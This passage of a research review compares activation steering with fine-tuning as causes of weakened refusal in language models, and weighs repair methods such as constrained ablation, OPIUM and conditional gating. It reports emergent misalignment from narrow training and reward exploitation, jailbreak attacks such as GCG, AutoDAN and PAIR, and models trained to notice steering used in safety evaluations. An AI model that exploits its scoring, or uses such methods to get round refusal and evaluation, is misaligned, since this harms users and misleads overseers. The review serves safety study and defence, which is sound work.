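Researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the effect can arise in reinforcement learning when a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, and even from rewards with no harmful content. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the damaged model towards honesty with a vector from the original model cut the rate to 24.2%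 or 20.8%, depending on the method.

That partial repair fits other evidence that narrow fine-tuning works somewhat like a steering vector. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a finding that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction in the residual stream. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and those it caused on evaluation prompts. If narrow training shifts activations in a similar way on every prompt, that would help explain why it affects answers to unrelated questions.

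### The two interventions point by point

| | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | Weights, which affect the activations on every input |
| How to switch it off | Set α to zero | Remove the adapter, or return to a saved copy of the original weights |
| How to set the dose | Choose α, for each request if necessary | Choose the data, the learning rate and the length of training |
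| Can a harmless aim cause damage? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the first few tokens a weak point? | Probably | Probably, with stronger evidence |

Steering's clearest advantage is that developers can switch it off or adjust it instantly. The advantage is smaller over LoRA, because developers can also remove or scale down an adapter. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) scaled down an adapter that had taught Gemma-2-9B a new skill but cut its GSM8K mathematics score from 82.8% to 13.0%. At half strength, the score recovered to 78.1%, but success at the new skill fell from 95% to 43%. Scaling an adapter therefore involves much the same trade-off as choosing the steering strength α. With either method, being able to reverse the change helps only if the developer finds out that the model has become unsafe.

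Steering strength and the amount of fine-tuning are harder to control than the table suggests. Doubling the steering strength α does not necessarily double its effect, and the most harmful strength differs between models. Fine-tuning can do much of its damage early. In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of training. Stopping sooner would have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

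Steering and fine-tuning for harmless purposes cause overlapping amounts of damage. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xiong and colleagues found that steering raised harmful compliance by 16 points with the compliance vector and 11.5 with the JSON vector, while Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised it by 15.8 points with Alpaca and 11.5 with Dolly. The close match is a coincidence, since the studies used different requests and judges. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the instruction datasets did far more damage than steering with typical random vectors or autoencoder features, which produced harmful answers only 4.6% of the time. But fine-tuning on the medical and mathematics datasets did less damage than those vectors. The damage can depend more on the data or vector than on whether the model is fine-tuned or steered.

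There is some evidence that steering and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness at the start of the reply. Xiong and colleagues measured steering's effect early in the reply using a method that *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had applied to fine-tuned models. The earlier paper also reduced the damage from hostile fine-tuning by limiting how much training could change the first few tokens, which is stronger evidence than a measurement alone that fine-tuning exploits this weakness.

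Cao and colleagues located the change just before the reply begins. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but they acted on that information less. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the smaller gap causes the loss of refusal.

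The gap shrank because harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed where they were. This suggests a difference from steering, because a constant steering vector adds the same shift to both kinds of request and can change the gap only through what later layers do. Cao and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. Applying the same classifiers to steered models would show whether steering and fine-tuning leave models in the same state.

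Fine-tuning can also change the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted in all three, most of all early in training. A developer who relies on a refusal vector from the original model would therefore have to check that it still works after fine-tuning. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the original direction returns once the steering vector is removed.

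### Whether steering is safer and more precise

Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show that steering can make a model unsafe, but not that it is less safe than fine-tuning. The researchers compare steered models only with unsteered ones, and rely on earlier work for evidence about fine-tuning. They note that people often present steering as a precise and potentially safer alternative to fine-tuning, and describe their results as showing the opposite.

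*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* compares steering with fine-tuning on the same six open models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on insecure code and recorded its activations on the same prompts before and after training. They used the average difference as a steering vector, which they tripled and added to the original model's activations. They then tested the original, fine-tuned and steered versions on the same harmful requests with the same judge. The table gives the share of coherent harmful answers.

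| Model | StrongREJECT: original | StrongREJECT: fine-tuned | StrongREJECT: steered | HEx-PHI: original | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned | HEx-PHI: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
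| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, and the paper concludes that it is generally the more severe threat. That conclusion depends on the steering strength, because the comparisons used the vector at three times its natural size. At its natural size, the same vector made Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers to 0.3% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The steered rate was 37.4% at two and a half times the natural size and zero at five times, where the text was no longer coherent. Even at the natural size, the two interventions aren't matched in strength, since the vector acts at only a few layers while training changes the model more widely.

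The results also aren't fully consistent. With the vector tripled, the paper reports a rate of 23.3% for Qwen3.5-27B in its main results but 12.8% in its test of different strengths. That gap is larger than the difference between steering and fine-tuning for this model.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code hardly affected its answers to StrongREJECT requests, but steering the model with an amplified vector from that training made it unsafe. The study found no comparable rise in unsafe answers with vectors from models trained on secure code, which suggests that the effect wasn't simply due to a long vector disturbing the activations. So even if a fine-tuned model passes safety tests, a developer can't assume that a vector built from it is safe.

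In the study, steering was more precise than fine-tuning in one respect. The fine-tuned models often put unrequested code into their harmful answers, and the steered models did so less. The vector carried over the general change in behaviour with less of the narrow coding task. This made the harmful answers more usable, but it would also help a developer who wanted only a general trait. However, fine-tuning beat every steering method on the AxBench score.

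These results all concern a vector derived from deliberately unsafe training data. For harmless aims, steering and fine-tuning can still only be compared by analogy between separate studies. A fair test would take one purpose, such as JSON output, adjust both methods until they produced the same share of valid JSON, and send both models the same harmful requests. It would also need several training runs, because results vary so much with the random seed. There is good evidence that steering is easier to undo than fine-tuning, but not yet that it is safer.

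### Training a model to notice steering

Developers can also combine fine-tuning with steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. They were testing the assumption, behind the use of steering in safety evaluations, that a model cannot tell when it is being steered. The best of the seven, Qwen2.5-32B, detected vectors for unfamiliar concepts 95.5% of the time and had no false positives.

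Training this model to notice steering made it less safe. On 100 requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of direct harmful requests, its harmful-compliance rate without steering rose from 1% to 23%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then steered both versions with a vector built to produce harmful compliance. At the greatest strength, the rate reached 19% in the original model and 55% in the trained one. Steering added 18 points in the original model and 32 in the trained one, so the training gave no protection against it.

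Learning to detect steering is a doubtful explanation for the initial rise in harmful compliance. Half of the training examples came from Alpaca, which the researchers included to preserve the model's general abilities. They say the model became less safe despite these examples, but in experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on Alpaca alone raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, exactly the rise seen here. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and training settings differed. Training another copy of the model on only the Alpaca half would show how much of the damage those examples caused.

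The safety test covers only one model. The rise from 1 to 23 requests out of 100 is too large for sampling error to explain, but the judge matched patterns in the text, so the true rate of harmful answers could be somewhat lower.

### Steering during fine-tuning

A second combination uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can compute one as a difference in means, starting from only a description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, they instead add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The idea is that the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, so training builds less of it into the weights.

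*Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared preventative steering with run-time steering in Qwen2.5-7B trained on 1,000 new facts. The training made the model hallucinate more, so Chen and Arditi adjusted each method until hallucination returned to its original level. Without steering, the trained model answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly. Accuracy fell to 79% with preventative steering and to 37% when they subtracted the vector at run time. Run-time steering also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, while preventative steering largely preserved it. Both methods had the same effect on hallucination, so the comparison is fair, and run-time steering clearly did more damage to the model's other abilities. Chen and Arditi did not test refusal.

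Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added that test in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages either hallucination or sycophancy, while steering with the matching vector at strengths from 0 (no steering) to 3. The table shows how harmful compliance changed between strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | Hallucination data, HarmBench | Sycophancy data, HarmBench | Sycophancy data, unsafe XSTest prompts |
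|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Steering against hallucination cut harmful compliance on HarmBench by 39 to 85 points, while MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have seen almost no change. The vector also affected refusal much more than hallucination, its intended target. By the judge's scores, at least 70% of the hallucination trait remained in every model.

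However, these improvements are relative to models damaged by fine-tuning without steering. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 8% of harmful requests after training on the sycophancy data and 61% after training on the hallucination data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data eroded refusal and that the vector mostly counteracted this. They give no HarmBench rates for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether preventative steering restored the original level of safety. It is also unclear how much the vector's direction matters, because adding a random vector of equal length during training might also have interfered with what the model learned from the data.

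The results for sycophancy differed between benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance rose on HarmBench and fell on XSTest, while the reverse happened on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, rose by 17 points on XSTest and showed no net change on HarmBench. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks could have judged the same vector safe, harmful or beneficial, depending on which one they chose.

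Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. This matters little for the large falls with the hallucination vector, which appeared in all three models and at several strengths. But the 3.7-point rise for sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than the typical difference Cao and colleagues found between runs with different seeds, so it could easily disappear or change sign if someone repeated the training.

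Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models at run time, but measured only the traits and the coherence of the text. Their audit therefore can't show whether steering during training is safer than steering afterwards. The measurements of trait strength don't allow a fair comparison either, because the original models expressed the traits far less than the fine-tuned ones before any steering.

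## Whether the safety cost can be removed without losing the steering effect

When steering makes a model less safe, the loss of safety may be inseparable from the new behaviour, or it may come from a badly chosen vector that a better one could replace without changing the behaviour. For a particular vector, a repair that restores safety can show that the loss was avoidable, provided that it keeps the target effect and doesn't simply make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

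The linear picture from earlier sections suggests which vectors a repair should be able to fix. Let t be the direction that produces the target behaviour and w the direction of the model's harm score, both of length one, and let c be the cosine between them. A steering vector v changes the behaviour in proportion to v·t and the harm score in proportion to v·w. Among vectors of length one that leave the harm score alone (v·w = 0), the largest possible target effect is:

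√(1 − c²)

Steering along t has an effect of 1. If c is −0.3, keeping the harm score from falling therefore removes less than 5% of the effect. If c is −0.9, it removes 56%, and if c is −1, no effect remains, because the target behaviour and the loss of safety are then the same change. By this reasoning, a developer should be able to repair a vector for a trait or an output format. A vector that reduces over-refusal works by lowering the harm score, so repairing it should fail unless later layers treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

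### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci look for a single direction r̂, of length one, whose removal makes a steering vector safe:

v* = v − (v·r̂)r̂

They then stretch v* back to the original length of v. Removing the known refusal direction in this way restores little of the lost safety, so they learn r̂ by optimisation instead:

choose r̂ to minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε₁ and L_refusal ≤ ε₂

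L_safety measures how much steering weakens refusal of harmful requests. It compares the probabilities that two models give to a short list of words typical of refusals:

D(p, q) = sum over refusal words s of p(s) × log[p(s)/q(s)]

Here p comes from the unsteered model and q from the model with the repaired vector. D is positive when steering makes the refusal words less likely and negative when it makes them more likely. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering L_safety after refusal has returned to its original level.

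The first constraint preserves the target effect. L_effect is the ordinary KL divergence, over all words, between the model with the repaired vector and with the original one, on prompts that bring out the target behaviour. Keeping it below the small tolerance ε₁ means the model writes much the same text with either vector. The second constraint limits false refusals. L_refusal applies D to harmless requests with the two models swapped, so it is positive when steering has made refusal words more likely. Li and Kasneci set its tolerance, ε₂, to zero.

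The optimiser enforces each constraint by adding it to the loss with a weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it is met. Training uses 1,844 harmful requests, 1,000 pseudo-harmful prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench, and 800 or 900 prompts for each target behaviour. It takes 90 to 120 minutes on one GPU.

Li and Kasneci repaired vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The table gives the average harmful-compliance rate over the three behaviours and seven kinds of request, and the share of the original target effect that the repaired vectors kept.

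| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with repaired vector | Target effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

With the repaired vectors, the highest rate for any combination of behaviour and request type in Llama-3.1-8B also fell from 51.2% to 8.3%, compared with 4.7% without steering. The vectors kept the least of the target effect in Qwen2.5-14B, only about 75% when steering towards the behaviours.

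The optimiser's training data included direct requests and three attacks that wrap a request in a fixed template. Li and Kasneci also tested three attacks that were not in that data: GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters; AutoDAN, which searches for a readable jailbreak prompt; and PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the change in harmful compliance from the unsteered baseline, in percentage points, first with the original vectors and then with the repaired ones.

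| Unseen attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.9 → +0.7 | +12.4 → +1.9 |
| AutoDAN | +16.2 → −19.2 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +14.3 → +0.1 |
| PAIR | +5.5 → +1.4 | +8.0 → +2.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

These averages over the three behaviours include one partial failure. When Li and Kasneci steered Llama-3.1-8B towards corrigibility at three times the training strength, the repaired vector still raised harmful compliance by 7.1 points on direct requests and 12.5 points under prefix injection. The original vector had raised it by 43.7 and 47.2 points, so the repair removed most of the increase, but a model steered that strongly would still be unsafe.

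### What happens without the constraints

Li and Kasneci repeated the corrigibility repair on Llama-3.1-8B without one or both constraints to see what each contributes. All the figures are changes from the unsteered model. The behaviour score runs from 0 to 10, and the other two columns are in percentage points.

| Vector | Harmful compliance | Behaviour score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
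| Original | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
| Repaired with both constraints | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| Without the false-refusal constraint | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
| Without the effect constraint | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Without either | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Dropping both constraints gives the lowest harmful compliance, about 2 points below the full repair, so the resulting vector would rank first if harmful compliance were the only measure. But it also raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by 50 points compared with the unsteered model. The behaviour score collapses because a model that refuses most questions has little chance to show the behaviour.

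Loosening the constraint on the target effect also shows how steep the trade-off between safety and control is. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-14B, the original vector raised harmful compliance by 9.9 points and the behaviour score by 1.64. With the strictest tolerance, the repaired vector kept 93% of the increase in behaviour score and left harmful compliance 2.7 points below the baseline. A tolerance ten times looser lowered harmful compliance by only another 1.3 points, but cut the effect on behaviour to 40% of the original. The trade-off exists, but the original vector was so far from the best available compromise that most of the reduction in harmful compliance required only a small loss of steering effect.

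### What it means to remove one direction

Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's safety cost comes from a separable component. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because removing a direction from a vector v and then restoring its length can produce any vector of the same length less than 90° from v. For any unit vector u in that range, if r̂ points along v − (v·u)u, removing r̂ from v leaves (v·u)u, which can be stretched to the length of v. The optimiser's success therefore shows that this range contains a vector with the wanted effect and little of the damage. This means the trade-off was avoidable, but it doesn't show that the original vector contained a distinct harmful component.

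The same operation can also add a push towards refusal. Suppose a vector has two components, 1.00 towards the target behaviour and −0.10 towards refusal. Removing the refusal axis would leave (1.00, 0). Removing the direction (0.20, −0.98) instead leaves about (0.94, 0.19), which keeps nearly all of the target effect but favours refusal. Something like this probably happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where the repaired vectors brought harmful compliance 8.8 points below the unsteered rate. Removing only a harmful component should have returned compliance to the unsteered rate.

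Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing two lowered harmful compliance slightly further than removing one, but more than halved the target effect. Removing four or eight brought no clear gain. They take this to suggest that a single direction captures the problem. However, removing several directions and restoring the length can produce exactly the same set of vectors as removing one, so the differences must come from how well the optimiser searched.

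The repair has to be learned separately for each steering vector. The repair directions learned for three behaviours had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84, so they overlap only partly. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three from a new vector for sycophancy, harmful compliance rose by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. A repair learned for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the baseline. Before any repair, the sycophancy vector had increased harmful compliance while raising the behaviour score by only 0.05 on the ten-point scale.

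The test closest to the JSON vector used a vector for shorter answers, also in Qwen2.5-7B. The original vector raised harmful compliance by 8.0 points on average. The repaired version lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much, but false refusals on XSTest rose by 0.8 points. This result fits the geometric prediction that a format need not overlap much with refusal.

### Matching two reference models

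Aravindan and colleagues repair vectors by comparing internal representations instead of words. Their method, OPIUM, starts from the original vector v_A and adjusts a new vector v to make this sum small:

L(v) = ‖z(v, a) − z(v_A, a)‖² + λ‖z(v, b) − z(v_B, b)‖²

Here z(v, a) is the activation at the last token of prompt a, in a later layer than the one where v is added. To repair a trait vector, the researchers use harmless prompts for a and harmful ones for b, and set v_B to zero. The first term makes the model behave on harmless prompts as it does with the original vector, and the second makes it behave on harmful prompts as it does without steering. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Like constrained ablation, the method keeps the vector's original length, but it can turn the vector in any direction. It needs only 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

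Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. Aravindan and colleagues report that repaired vectors brought harmful compliance below the unsteered baseline while keeping the trait in all their tests of this kind, which cover corrigibility and survival instinct. They measured the traits with 80 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, which may not reflect how the model writes. The plotted results are labelled "best optimized", which suggests that the researchers chose them from several attempts.

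They then used the method in reverse to repair a refusal vector. In this version, the first term makes the model refuse harmful requests as it does with the original vector, and the second makes it treat harmless requests as it does without steering. They counted full and partial answers to 318 harmless prompts from FalseReject and harmful compliance on 320 direct requests.

| Model and vector | Full answers to harmless prompts | Full or partial answers | Harmful compliance |
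|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 56.3% | 95.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 88.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repaired | 61.3% | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 43.7% | 56.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 51.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repaired | 41.0% | 54.1% | 20.3% |

The repair restored answers to harmless prompts but lost much of the safety gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original refusal vector reduced harmful compliance by 18.4 points, and the repaired vector reduced it by 5.0. The repaired model still gave more full answers and complied with fewer harmful requests than the unsteered model. But each of these differences is about 16 prompts, not much more than the 12-prompt difference between the paper's two baseline measurements for this model.

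In Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired vector recovered 43% of the lost full answers but removed 50% of the safety gain. If both rates change in proportion to steering strength, a developer could get about the same result by halving the strength of the original vector. The repair therefore made the model less cautious without clearly making it better at telling harmful from harmless requests. This is expected from the geometry when the target behaviour is refusal itself.

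Aravindan and colleagues also describe a case where the two terms conflict. A vector that makes the model answer in another language should make it refuse in that language too. But the unsteered model refuses in English, so the safety term pulls the repaired vector back towards English. The same conflict could arise with a vector that makes the model answer in JSON, if the developer wants refusals that a program can parse.

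### Putting refusals into the vector's training data

A developer could also avoid the damage by building the vector differently. Xiong and colleagues built their original compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions. They then built a safety-aware version from 50 harmless instructions, where the wanted reply was to comply, and 50 harmful requests, where it was to refuse. They tested this version on Llama-3-8B.

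| Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance, direct requests | Harmful compliance, CoP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| Safety-aware vector | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The safety-aware vector avoided nearly all the damage, but it is hard to tell whether it still reduced false refusals. The unsteered model refused only two of the 100 harmless requests, so one vector removed two refusals and the other removed one. A vector that barely changed the model would have produced similar figures. A clearer test would need a model with more false refusals to remove, such as Gemma-7B, which refused 18%.

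In a larger experiment by Goyal and Daumé, however, adding refusals of harmful requests to the training examples made little difference, and every method still lowered safety under attack. Including these refusals therefore doesn't reliably prevent a vector meant to reduce over-refusal from making the model less safe, especially when users attempt jailbreaks.

### Steering only some requests

Conditional steering keeps the vector and restricts when it acts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a second vector that represents a class of requests, such as harmful ones, and measured how closely each activation matches it:

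h′ = h + gαv, where g is 1 if the match passes a threshold and 0 otherwise

Lee and colleagues used this gate to add a refusal vector only for harmful requests. On 450 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat, from 53.1% to 86.2% in a version of OLMo and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. On 500 harmless Alpaca instructions, refusals rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. Alpaca instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, though, and Lee and colleagues had also used Alpaca for the harmless examples when they built and tuned the gate.

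A developer with a harmless vector would want the opposite rule, which steers only the requests that look harmless. Lee and colleagues point out that reversing the comparison makes the gate select exactly the requests it had left alone. Steering can then raise harmful compliance only on harmful requests that the detector misses:

rise with the gate = share of harmful requests missed × rise among the missed requests

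The developer also loses the target effect on every harmless request that the detector flags. With gating, the result therefore depends on the detector's accuracy, and the detector can miss harmful requests as well as flag harmless ones.

The remaining risk depends on how well the detector catches unfamiliar harmful requests. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested detectors on a category of harm that was missing from their small set of labelled examples. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the better of two detectors caught 74.2% of the harmful prompts. With that detector, a JSON vector that adds 11.5 points of harmful compliance would still add about 3 points if the missed requests were typical. The increase may well be larger, because a jailbreak that hides the harm from the detector has probably also removed much of the model's safety margin.

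In Bosco and Srinivasan's main experiments, a gate removed the false refusals that steering added on XSTest, but it worked less well on an unfamiliar benchmark. They steered Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention, towards refusal. With the vector always on, harmful compliance under prefix injection fell from 98% to 5%, but refusals of pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest rose from 12% to 86%. Applying the vector only when a detector flagged the prompt kept harmful compliance at 5% and returned false refusals to 12%. The detector had learned from prompts of the same kind, but not from OR-Bench. On that benchmark's hard subset, it flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and the gated model refused 46.3%.

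They also tried a much simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. It refused 47.5% of the OR-Bench prompts and protected the model about as well as the steering did, so the steering added nothing to the defence beyond what the detector provided.

Detectors can also react to the wrong feature of a prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector at first flagged 78% of harmless prompts written inside a jailbreak template, but it flagged none after they added such prompts to its training data. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector caught all 100 prompts optimised to evade it, but the same kind of attack weakened the detector in a transformer, the type of model that most developers steer.

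### Adjusting the strength to the risk

With a graded gate, borderline requests get a weaker push. For models that read images, Park and colleagues compute a risk score ρ between 0 and 1 from how closely the opening of a trial response resembles a typical refusal. They then move the activation that fraction of the way towards μ, the average activation at the same point in refusals:

h′ = h + ρ(μ − h)

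At ρ = 0 nothing changes, and at ρ = 1 the refusal activation replaces the original. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method cut harmful compliance on five benchmarks from 40–59% to 3–14% without changing scores on general tests. In two other models, the score on one of those tests, MM-Vet, fell by about 2 points.

Park and colleagues calculate the risk score from a version of the request that includes a safety instruction and a description of the picture. Giving LLaVA that version every time protected it about as well as the graded gate, but lowered its MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 28.6. Using the longer version only to estimate risk kept the MM-Vet score at 30.5. The graded gate therefore avoided this loss, although most ordinary questions about pictures are not borderline cases, where a mistaken risk score would do the most harm.

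Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, build the condition into the steering itself. In place of a fixed vector, they add λΔh, where Δ is a learned matrix and λ sets the strength. They choose Δ to satisfy two conditions:

Δh ≈ 0 for harmless requests, and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones

Here r is the refusal direction. To meet the first condition, the method restricts Δ to directions in which a sample of harmless activations has almost no component. This needs no threshold, but it depends on the sample, as a detector does. The activations of a harmless request unlike any in the sample may have a component in those directions, and the matrix will then push them towards refusal.

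These methods all add refusal to harmful requests. There is less evidence on gating vectors that have a harmless purpose, and it is less encouraging. Siu and colleagues' gated vector for reducing hallucination still weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, but their gate detected the target task rather than harm. A gate that withholds the vector from harmful requests might do better, but it would also need testing against jailbreaks.

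### How far the evidence for separability goes

The repairs show that the trade-off between steering and safety is avoidable for traits and answer length. A single better vector is enough to prove this for a given model and behaviour, and Li and Kasneci found one for most of the combinations they tried. The results are weaker evidence about other vectors, because the three main behaviours were the ones that responded most reliably to steering, the three additional ones were tested on a single model, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

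The overall averages could overstate the repair's effect, because four of the seven kinds of request they include also appeared in training. But on the three unseen attacks alone, the average rise still fell from 11.6 points to 1.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.5 to 1.8 in Qwen2.5-14B, so the overlap is a smaller problem than it first appears.

The training loss is a rough measure of safety because it counts only refusal words in the first four tokens. A vector could achieve a low loss by making the model open with a refusal and then give harmful help. The final test guards against this because the StrongREJECT judge scored complete answers. The loss is more of a concern for new kinds of vector, since a persona might refuse in unusual words and a JSON vector might put the refusal after several tokens of formatting, too late to be counted.

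Part of the safety gain in Llama-3.1-8B may also come from extra caution. With the repaired vectors, the model refused 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more of the XSTest prompts than with the original vectors. This increase mostly returned false refusals to the unsteered level, which met the repair's constraint but undid a reduction that some developers would have welcomed.

The safety cost seems hardest to separate from the steering effect when a vector is meant to reduce over-refusal. The intended effect is fewer refusals of harmless requests and the safety cost is fewer refusals of harmful ones, so a constant vector can do little to produce one without the other. Adding refusal examples failed for Goyal and Daumé, OPIUM's results on Llama-3.1-8B don't suggest a way around the problem, and the target effect of Xiong and colleagues' safety-aware vector was too small to count as an exception.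 A gate can treat harmless and harmful requests differently, but only as well as its detector can distinguish them.
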